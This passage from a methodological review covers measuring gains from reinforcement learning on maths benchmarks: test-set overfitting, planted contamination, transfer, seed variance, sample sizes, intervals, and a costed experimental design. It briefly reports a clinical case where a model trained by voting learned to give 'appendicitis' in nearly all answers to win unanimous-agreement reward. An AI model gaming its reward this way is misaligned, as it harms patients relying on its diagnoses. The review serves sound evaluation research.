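Only the gap for the smaller model on GSM8K is clearly larger than the noise from sampled answers. Chen and colleagues also varied the algorithm, model, subject, drift penalty and temperature. All twenty resulting gaps are positive, ranging from about 0.2% to 1.6%. Training on the test questions therefore probably gives an advantage, but usually of less than a point.

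#### Little overfitting or an insensitive benchmark

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are inadequate, because a test that gives no advantage to a model trained on its questions can't distinguish general skill from a narrow fit to that style of problem. The same scores also support a more favourable conclusion. When the training and test problems come from the same source, a researcher would expect equal scores if the model had learned something common to all of them during RL and had memorised little.

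The oracle's scores suggest that it memorised little. After training on the MATH test problems, the larger model still got 26% of them wrong. Training made five passes with five solutions per problem, which was evidently too little to memorise the answers. The oracle is therefore not the upper bound that its name suggests. Training the larger model on just a tenth of the MATH training split also gave 73.6% accuracy, almost the full gain, as if the model had quickly learned something that applied to most problems.

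Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where the gap was 5% to 36%. That comparison is hard to interpret because supervised training on the MATH test split lowered the smaller model's score from 62.2% to 40.0%, and the reported supervised oracle scores on HeadQA are identical to the untrained models' scores.

Their further tests give some support to the complaint about benchmarks. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80, ordered by how much their wording differed from the training problems. The larger model gained 7.3 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The loss is only two problems, but the gains shrank with each less similar set. In another test, they changed a mathematical rule in each problem, for example by requiring addition before multiplication. The larger RL-trained model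 scored 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones. They don't report how the untrained model did on the altered problems, so the drop can't be attributed to RL.

Averages can also hide some fitting to individual problems. Chen and colleagues divided MATH training problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest level solved 64.0% of its own training problems, up from 52.0%, while models trained on the other levels solved between 52.0% and 57.0% of those same problems. On test problems of the same level, it gained only 2.5 points, even though they had picked that checkpoint by its test score. This is weak evidence, because the test set appears to have only about 40 problems per level.

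### Training every model before testing it

A fine-tuned model may beat its base model only because it was trained on questions like the benchmark's. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed removing this advantage by giving every model relevant training before the test. Their method needs a suitable training set, and the choice of set can affect scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four sources, and the resulting MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points.

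Wang and Heckel's alternative first trains each model on a single labelled problem to learn the format, and then on the benchmark's questions, using majority-vote answers as labels. Changing the labelled problem moved the MATH-500 score by less than a point. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91.

Before this treatment, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27.1 points, but afterwards the gap almost vanished. The gap between a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and its RL-trained version shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8 on MATH-500 and from 14.6 to 2.9 on OlympiadBench. Wang and Heckel infer that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning.

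Two features of the comparison make that conclusion too strong. First, the scores before treatment came from other papers, which used their own prompts and settings. The base Llama's reported 0.6% on MATH-500 almost certainly reflects a problem with its output, so the gap shrank partly because the baseline was too low. Second, the treatment is itself RL on mathematics problems. If such training does improve reasoning, giving it to the base model would close the gap just as well. The results show that the base model can catch up with a little more training, but not what it learns from that training.

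Versions trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead, so the treatment doesn't erase every difference between models. Training all the models on the same questions also makes the comparison fairer, for the same reason that equal tuning does. The scores may still overestimate accuracy on new questions.

The labelled problem is essential for some tasks. On a clinical benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained by voting alone learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. It learned this because answers that agreed unanimously received the full reward, whatever illness the patient had.

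### Planting test problems in the training data

Researchers can only infer which benchmark problems were in a public model's pretraining data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, controlled this by adding the problems deliberately. They continued pretraining two copies of each of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one copy, they included the test problems of GSM8K and MBPP (a set of programming tasks) five times within the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both copies on the benchmarks' training problems, using supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

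The contaminated copy's score jumped when the test problems appeared in its training data, but its advantage had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. The advantage returned after post-training, when the contaminated copies led by more than 2 and up to 4 points in every run except one supervised run. Contamination can therefore inflate the gain from RL even when it has no visible effect on the base model's score, and comparing a trained model with its own base would count the extra points as improvement.

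RL usually brought out less of this advantage than supervised training did. After RL, the contaminated copies also did better, by a smaller margin, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two benchmarks that Kocyigit and Yildirim had not planted. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that RL turned some of the leaked material into general skill. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals could help with it. HumanEval is better evidence because it is a separate set of programming problems.

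The effects are small compared with the uncertainty. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the error bars around a difference can reach ±3.8 points, and they leave out the variation between training runs. The consistent direction across models makes a real effect more likely. Its size may be underestimated, because the supposedly clean copies started from public models that could already have been trained on the benchmarks. Five copies also can't represent every kind of contamination, so Qwen2.5's earlier exposure could have added more than 2 to 4 points on MATH-500.

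### Transfer from 64 training problems

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured how far learning spreads from the problems a model trains on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems, either by GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. They compared checkpoints that solved about the same share of the training problems, which was their measure of memorisation. Choosing checkpoints by their training scores adds no selection bias to the scores on other problems.

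The table shows pass@1 in percent for the untrained model and for checkpoints at two levels of memorisation.

| Test problems | Untrained | Supervised, about 60% memorised | RL, about 60% memorised | RL, about 80% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, solved in Python | 26 | 61 | 60 | 80 |
| The same problems, solved in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 72 |
| The same tasks with a new story | 29 | 31 | 38 | 49 |
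| Different problems of the same type | 24 | 19 | 33 | 34 |
| Unrelated programming problems | 22 | 22 | 35 | 37 |

At the same level of memorisation, RL transferred better than supervised training to every kind of problem. Supervised models failed more often in C++ partly because their programs were less likely to compile (17.6% of cases failed to compile, compared with 5.5% for RL). They also tended to choose the wrong algorithm when the story changed. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions transferred better than training on reference solutions, so part of RL's advantage may come from training on the model's own solutions. With 256 training problems, RL and supervised training performed about equally on new problems.

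RL still improved the model much more on the problems it had trained on. At 60% memorisation, the model had gained about 35 points on those problems but only 9 to 13 on different ones. Further training to 80% added 20 points on the training problems and only 1 or 2 on different ones, a gain small enough to be noise. A researcher who scored this model on its training problems would have seen a large late improvement that hardly extended to other problems.

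This seems to conflict with the near-zero Oracle Performance Gap, but the training differed. Chen and colleagues sampled about 25 solutions to each of thousands of problems. Zhang and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 64 problems, which the model usually failed at first, and took 170 steps to reach 60%. Few-example RL and test-time training on AIME, which makes 80 passes over 30 questions, are closer to the second case. The small gaps on MATH and GSM8K therefore don't show that a gain on those 30 questions would carry over to another year's contest.

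## A worked design for measuring a real gain

Suppose a laboratory plans to try 20 hyperparameter settings to test the claim that reinforcement learning on 16 problems raises a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics by 3 points. Choosing the best setting on a small benchmark, or prompting the untrained model poorly, could easily produce an apparent gain of that size, so the laboratory has to settle the design before it trains anything. It wants to estimate how much more accurate the trained model is than a well-prompted untrained model, averaged across the whole source of problems and the training runs that the recipe could produce.

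### Dividing the problems

| Set | Problems | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 | MATH training split | Reinforcement learning |
| Selection | 800 | Rest of the MATH training split | Choosing the prompt, hyperparameters and stopping step |
| Sealed test | 1,200 | MATH test problems outside MATH-500 | One final measurement |
| Fresh | 300 | Contests held after the models' training data ended | One final measurement |

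The sealed problems guard against reuse, and the fresh ones guard against contamination. Fresh problems are scarce. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, used 268 problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions.

Duan also removed every older test problem whose wording matched a problem in one of six public RL training sets. One of those sets contained 89% of the Omni-MATH problems Duan considered using. The laboratory should run the same check between its own sets.

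A colleague outside the project keeps the sealed and fresh problems until the final models exist, and the laboratory files a dated analysis plan. If the laboratory expects to evaluate on the sealed set several times, it can use a mechanism such as the Ladder for those evaluations.

### Choices made on the selection set

The laboratory first tries 20 combinations of prompt and temperature on the untrained model, using the selection set. It will try the same number of settings in training. It then trains and tests every version of the model with the best combination. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend a length limit that lets the model finish and an answer checker that recognises equivalent expressions. The laboratory saves the untrained model with the same training software it will use to save the trained ones, and scores all answers both strictly and leniently.

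Each of the 20 hyperparameter settings then gets one run of 250 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The laboratory scores all 100 checkpoints on the selection set, sampling one answer per problem each time. If the within-problem variance is 0.10, this sampling gives each score a standard error of 1.1 points, and the best of 100 equally good checkpoints would look 2.8 points better than it is, which is nearly the whole claimed gain. The laboratory therefore keeps only the winning setting and stopping step, discards the winning model, and trains five new models with new seeds.

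All five runs stop at the same step. *GCPO* (2026) follows this rule, evaluating every method and seed at step 250 on MATH-500. A run's score at a fixed step can be lower than its best. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), one of two runs peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other peaked at the last step. But fixing the stopping step makes it part of the recipe, and the five runs measure how well the recipe works with that step included.

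The laboratory trains two further groups of models:

- **A random-reward control.** Five runs use the same 16 problems, settings and seeds, with rewards decided by coin toss.
- **A second model family.** OLMo 2 is a good choice because its training data is public, so the laboratory can search it for the test problems. This model gets its own prompt search and a smaller search over five hyperparameter settings.

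The control needs its own search because its best settings can differ from those of the main runs. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing training problems across ten batch configurations, tuned the learning rate for each, and found that the best rates differed. A control that borrows the main runs' settings may underperform, which would exaggerate the benefit of the correct rewards.

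Before opening the sealed set, the laboratory checks its software by evaluating the untrained model twice with different evaluation seeds. The true difference is known to be zero, so a clear difference between the two evaluations would mean that something besides sampling had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind.

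### How many problems the test needs

Let $D_i$ be the trained model's accuracy on problem $i$ minus the untrained model's, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a true gain $\delta$. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real, it is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

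With $s=0.3$ and $\delta=0.03$, the test needs about 785 problems. Miller assumes a slightly larger standard deviation, one third, and gets 969. The same formula can be solved for the smallest gain that a given test can reliably detect, which is 3.8 points for 500 problems and 15.3 points for the 30 problems of one year's AIME.

Sampling more answers helps only a little, because $s^2$ has two parts:

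$$s^2=\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across problems, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' within-problem variances, and $k$ is the number of answers per problem. If both within-problem variances are 0.10 and $s=0.3$ with eight answers per problem, then $\omega^2=0.09-0.025=0.065$. The table shows the effect of changing $k$.

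| Answers per problem from each model | Standard deviation $s$ | Problems needed to detect 3 points | Smallest gain detectable with 30 problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 2,311 | 26.3 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 785 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 594 | 13.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 567 | 13.0 |

Even with unlimited answers per problem, a test with 30 problems could detect a 3-point gain only if $\omega$ were below 0.059. Training would have to raise accuracy by nearly the same amount on almost every problem. In practice, it raises accuracy a great deal on some problems and lowers it on others, and another contest would contain a different mix of these problems.

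The value $s = 0.3$ is an assumption, which the laboratory should check on the selection set. It is probably higher than the true value for two versions of one model. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, Sida Wang gives a standard error of 1 to 2 points for a paired comparison with averaged answers, which implies a per-problem standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.26. If $s$ were 0.15, 196 problems would be enough. But a few-example RL run that repairs the answer format can change many problems from almost always wrong to almost always right, which raises $s$.

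#### Problems that share a source

The formula assumes independent problems. A thousand test problems generated from a few templates don't satisfy this assumption, because variants of one template tend to be easy or hard together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of grade-school word problems. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each.

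Statisticians summarise this loss by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. Qiu's typical estimate for the templates was $\rho=0.74$. With that value, 1,000 problems made from 100 templates would be worth only about 130 independent ones.

Even a small correlation can matter. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the median estimated correlation between tasks from the same software repository was 0.037. If problems from the same mathematics contest were that similar, 300 fresh problems from ten contests would provide as much information as about 145 independent ones. These are correlations between scores, and correlations between gains may be smaller because pairing removes shared difficulty. The laboratory can estimate them from earlier results, and it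 should prefer many contests to a few large ones.

The design can't rely on the test data alone to correct for having only a handful of sources. Qiu tried a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case drawing whole sources at a time. For 40 programming tasks from two repositories, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 53% of the time. Intervals widened using correlations estimated from other models' results contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

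### How many training runs

Evaluation seeds and training seeds produce different kinds of noise. A new evaluation seed redraws each answer independently, so this noise averages out over problems and repetitions. A new training seed produces a different model, which can be better or worse on many problems at once.

Koyluoglu estimated this variation from 84 pairs of GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The runs in each pair differed only in their seed, and the mean absolute difference between them was 0.90 points. For normal errors, the expected absolute difference between two runs is 1.13 times the standard deviation of a single run, so that standard deviation is 0.80 points. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.40 to 0.60 points over three seeds for an average over six mathematics benchmarks. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that operate computers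 through the screen, reports differences of 0.4 to 0.9 points between the best and worst of three runs.

Few-example RL may be less stable than these larger training sets suggest. Xu and colleagues' three runs of majority-answer training ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 2.8, although Li and colleagues' three runs on one synthetic problem differed by only 0.3 points on MATH-500. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model made more difference than any change of data or recipe tested.

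If five runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, their average has a standard error of 0.36 points. The laboratory will be able to estimate the standard deviation only roughly from so few runs. With five runs, the 95% interval for it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with three runs, from 0.5 to 6.3 times.

Using the same seeds in two groups of runs can cancel some of the variation. The two methods compared in *The Illusion of Diversity* shared three seeds, and at 7 billion parameters the differences between them were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.26, less than half of what independent runs would give, although three pairs could show this by luck. The laboratory gives its control the same seeds as the main runs but shouldn't count on the benefit, because random rewards soon make the control's training diverge from theirs. If the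 control's runs vary by 30 points, as Mao and colleagues' did, five runs are too few to give a useful estimate of its average.

The plan must also specify what a seed changes. In *WinDOM*, the seed changed which training problems were sampled, their order, and the sampled solutions. In this design the 16 problems stay fixed, so the result applies only to them. A claim about any 16 problems chosen by a given rule would require a new set for each run.

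### From answers to a confidence interval

Each of the five trained models answers every test problem eight times, and the untrained model answers it 40 times. The analysis takes four steps:

1. For each problem, average the trained models' accuracy and subtract the untrained model's. This gives 1,200 differences $D_i$.
2. Average the differences to get the gain, and calculate their standard deviation $s_D$.
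3. Calculate the gain of each of the $S=5$ runs separately, and the standard deviation $s_{\text{run}}$ of those gains.
4. Combine the two sources of uncertainty:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_D^2}{n}+\frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{S}}.$$

The formula counts a small part of the noise twice, so it errs slightly on the wide side.

Suppose the five runs gain 3.9, 2.6, 3.4, 1.8 and 3.3 points, and the per-problem differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The average gain is 3.0 points. The problems contribute a standard error of 0.72 points and the runs contribute 0.36, which combine to 0.81. The 95% interval is 1.4 to 4.6 points.

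Treating only the runs as random would give a narrower interval of 2.0 to 4.0, but that interval would apply only to the gain on these 1,200 problems. Wang shows that variation between training seeds cannot replace the usual significance test. Statistically significant differences between pairs of seeds were more common than chance in the draw of questions would predict on one question-answering benchmark, and less common on another.

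A bootstrap must also use the problem as the unit of resampling. Each resample draws 1,200 problems with replacement and keeps all the answers to each one. Treating the 48,000 pairs of answers as independent would give a standard error of about 0.24 points instead of 0.72.

If the interval lies entirely below 3 points, the data are inconsistent with the claimed 3-point gain. If it runs from −0.5 to 3.5, the data are compatible with both the claimed gain and no gain, and the laboratory should report that it can't distinguish between them.

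#### Intervals for small sets

The normal approximation behind these intervals is accurate with 1,200 problems but fails with the few problems in a single contest. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 problems, normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer problems. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage.

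For one right-or-wrong answer per problem, they recommend the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p$ the observed score and $z=1.96$, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. If a model solves 6 of 30 problems, the normal interval is 5.7% to 34.3% and Wilson's is 9.5% to 37.3%. If it solves none, the normal interval shrinks to exactly zero, which would mean certainty, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 11.4%.

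To compare two models on the same problems, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that includes the correlation between the models' results. Their main simulations favour this method because they draw the true accuracies from the same prior it assumes. When the accuracies came from other distributions, the method's coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal interval's.

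When each model answers each problem once, an exact sign test is a simple alternative. It uses only the problems that exactly one model solves. If training turns eight of 30 problems from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 16.7 percentage points, but eleven fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 23% of the time.

#### Several comparisons

The laboratory plans four tests, so the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is higher than 5%. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05 divided by 4, 3, 2 and 1, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every pair of models, so that a researcher can't correct only for the comparisons that look good. The table continues the invented example.

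| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained model, sealed test | 0.0004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Second model family, sealed test | 0.012 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Correct and random rewards, sealed test | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Trained and untrained model, fresh problems | 0.21 | 0.05 | No |

In this example, the laboratory could claim a gain on old problems in two model families, but not yet that correct rewards caused the gain or that it extends to new problems.

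To have 80% power at the strictest threshold, a test with $s=0.3$ needs 1,115 problems instead of 785, so the sealed set has 1,200. The 20 hyperparameter settings need no correction for multiple comparisons because the laboratory tests only the winning setting on the sealed set. If it tested all 20 there, a simple correction would raise the requirement to about 1,490 problems.

Averaging over five runs reduces the noise further. If runs vary by 0.8 points, the standard error is 0.84 points even if every run improves exactly the same problems, and the sealed test can detect a gain of 2.8 points at the strictest threshold. The 300 fresh problems can detect a gain of 4.4 points at the ordinary 5% level. A non-significant result on them is therefore weak evidence against a 3-point gain, and the laboratory should report the interval instead of concluding that there was no gain.

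### Gains that repeat across runs

Per-problem results contain more information than the average. If training has a consistent effect, the same problems will tend to improve in each run, whereas lucky answers will make different problems appear to improve each time.

Duan tested this on two small base models, with eight publicly released or newly trained versions of a distilled DeepSeek model and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Each trained model answered every problem 64 times. The main analysis covers the problems that a base model solved in at most about a tenth of its attempts, and it counts only runs from different groups as independent. Duan splits the runs into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and calculates the rank correlation $r$ between the halves. For an even number of runs, the reliability of the average over all of them is

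$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

The noise ceiling, $\sqrt R$, is the highest correlation with the average gains that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach. It was 0.89 for the distilled model's five independent runs and 0.90 for Qwen's eight. Qwen's ceiling implies that the average gains from two groups of four runs would have a correlation of about 0.68, which is far too high to be explained by luck in the sampled answers.

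Single runs agree much less. The effect shared between runs made up 28% of the variance in one run's per-problem gains for the distilled model and 36% for Qwen. Sampling noise made up 5% and 7%. The remaining variance reflected real effects specific to that run. An existing checkpoint is still a useful guide to which problems the next run will improve. The average correlation between its gains and those of an unrelated run on the same base model was 0.52 for the distilled model and 0.34 for Qwen. Every signal Duan tested that was available before training, such as the base model's success rate, predicted the new run less well.

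Subtracting the same estimate of the untrained model's accuracy from every run's accuracy puts any error in that estimate into all the gains, where it looks like agreement between runs. With separate estimates, Duan's ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, and the correlations between one checkpoint and a new run fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The laboratory can avoid the problem by dividing the untrained model's 40 answers into five groups of eight, one for each run. If a third of the variation in true gains is shared, as in Duan's runs, the gains of two runs should then correlate at about 0.24. That would be easy to distinguish from chance with 1,200 problems, where chance correlations have a standard error of 0.03, but with 30 problems the standard error is 0.18.

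Agreement between runs rules out luck, but other explanations remain. Duan had excluded Qwen problems on which the untrained model often failed to give a final answer. With those problems included, the shared part rose from 36% to 87% of the variance, because all the runs had learned to give one. Runs could also agree because they recall the same memorised solutions, although here the ceiling was still 0.89 on competition problems from 2025 and 2026. Agreement also does not show whether the average improved, since training can consistently improve results on some problems and worsen them on others.

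The two base models' gains correlated at only 0.25. The laboratory should therefore expect its second model family to improve on different problems, and should compare only the average gains.

The design should also avoid counting individual problems as learned or forgotten. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) labelled training problems as hard if a model solved them at most 10% of the time. When they evaluated the same checkpoint twice with 32 answers per problem, the two sets of hard problems differed about 81% as much as sets from separately trained models. With 8 to 16 answers per problem, labels from repeated evaluations overlapped by 63% to 73%, and they projected that 90% overlap would require 242 answers per problem. This much noise makes a list of newly solved problems unreliable, though correlations over many problems can still be informative.

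### Comparison with published standards

In their position paper on the hidden costs of RLVR, Wu and colleagues propose a minimum standard. First, researchers should give the trained and untrained models the same number of tries, plot accuracy against that number, and report results from at least three seeds with an interval or standard deviation. Second, they should report how often each model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Third, they should test for contamination by giving the model part of each problem, and include at least one benchmark that shows no sign of contamination.

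They support the standard by re-evaluating released models with 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3's AIME 2024 score was 30.9% in the re-evaluation, compared with a published 46.7%. Some models scored higher than their developers had reported, one of them by 6.4 points on AMC.

A study could meet this standard and still overfit its test set, because the standard allows researchers to choose the checkpoint on the benchmark they report. It also doesn't specify whether the three seeds must be separate training runs. Its example of a clean benchmark, AIME 2025, has 30 problems, which is too few to confirm a 3-point gain. The 16-problem study adds the sealed test, the separate training runs, the power calculation and the random-reward control. The study should also adopt two practices from the standard. It can plot pass@k up to k = 8 from the eight answers it already collects per problem, and it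 can count unanswered problems with little extra work.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for repeated evaluations on small benchmarks and the release of code, prompts and model outputs. The outputs are especially useful because others can use them to recalculate paired differences without running the models. Miller recommends paired differences, standard errors that account for questions drawn from the same source, and a power calculation. None of these recommendations covers the choice of checkpoint.

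### Cost and a cheaper version

In Koyluoglu's runs, 250 steps on the 1.7-billion-parameter model took a median of 8.6 hours on one H100 GPU, with 128 solutions per step (eight for each of 16 problems). Those runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If time grows in proportion to model size, a run on the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 35 hours.

The full design has 40 training runs: 25 for the two hyperparameter searches, ten for the final models of the two families, and five for the control. Together, the runs take about 1,400 GPU-hours. The evaluations require about 430,000 answers, which add at most 470 GPU-hours at the speed of training. The cheaper version in the table has eleven runs. The prices assume a rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

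| | Full design | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter settings, and prompts for the untrained model | 20 | 5 |
| Final training runs, and control runs | 5 each | 3 each |
| Second model family | Yes | No |
| Sealed test problems | 1,200 | 800 |
| Fresh problems | 300 | 300 |
| Answers per problem and run | 8 | 4 |
| Formal comparisons | 4 | 1 |
| Smallest detectable gain (points) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
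| GPU-hours | 1,900 | 460 |
| Price | $4,700 | $1,100 |

The smaller version can still test the main claim, the gain over the untrained model on sealed problems. It can't support claims about other model families, and its results for the control and the fresh problems are only descriptive. A search over five settings may miss the best setting, so the study could underestimate what the method can do.

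The design's weakest point is the number of training runs. The smallest detectable gain of 3.1 points depends on the assumption that runs vary by 0.8 points, which three runs can barely check. If runs actually vary by 3 points, the smallest detectable gain is at least 5.6 points. A laboratory with a slightly larger budget should add training runs before it adds answers per problem. If money is tighter, it could skip the search and take its settings from earlier work. Tuning the untrained model's prompt is worth keeping in any version, since testing five prompts on 800 problems takes only about four GPU-hours.
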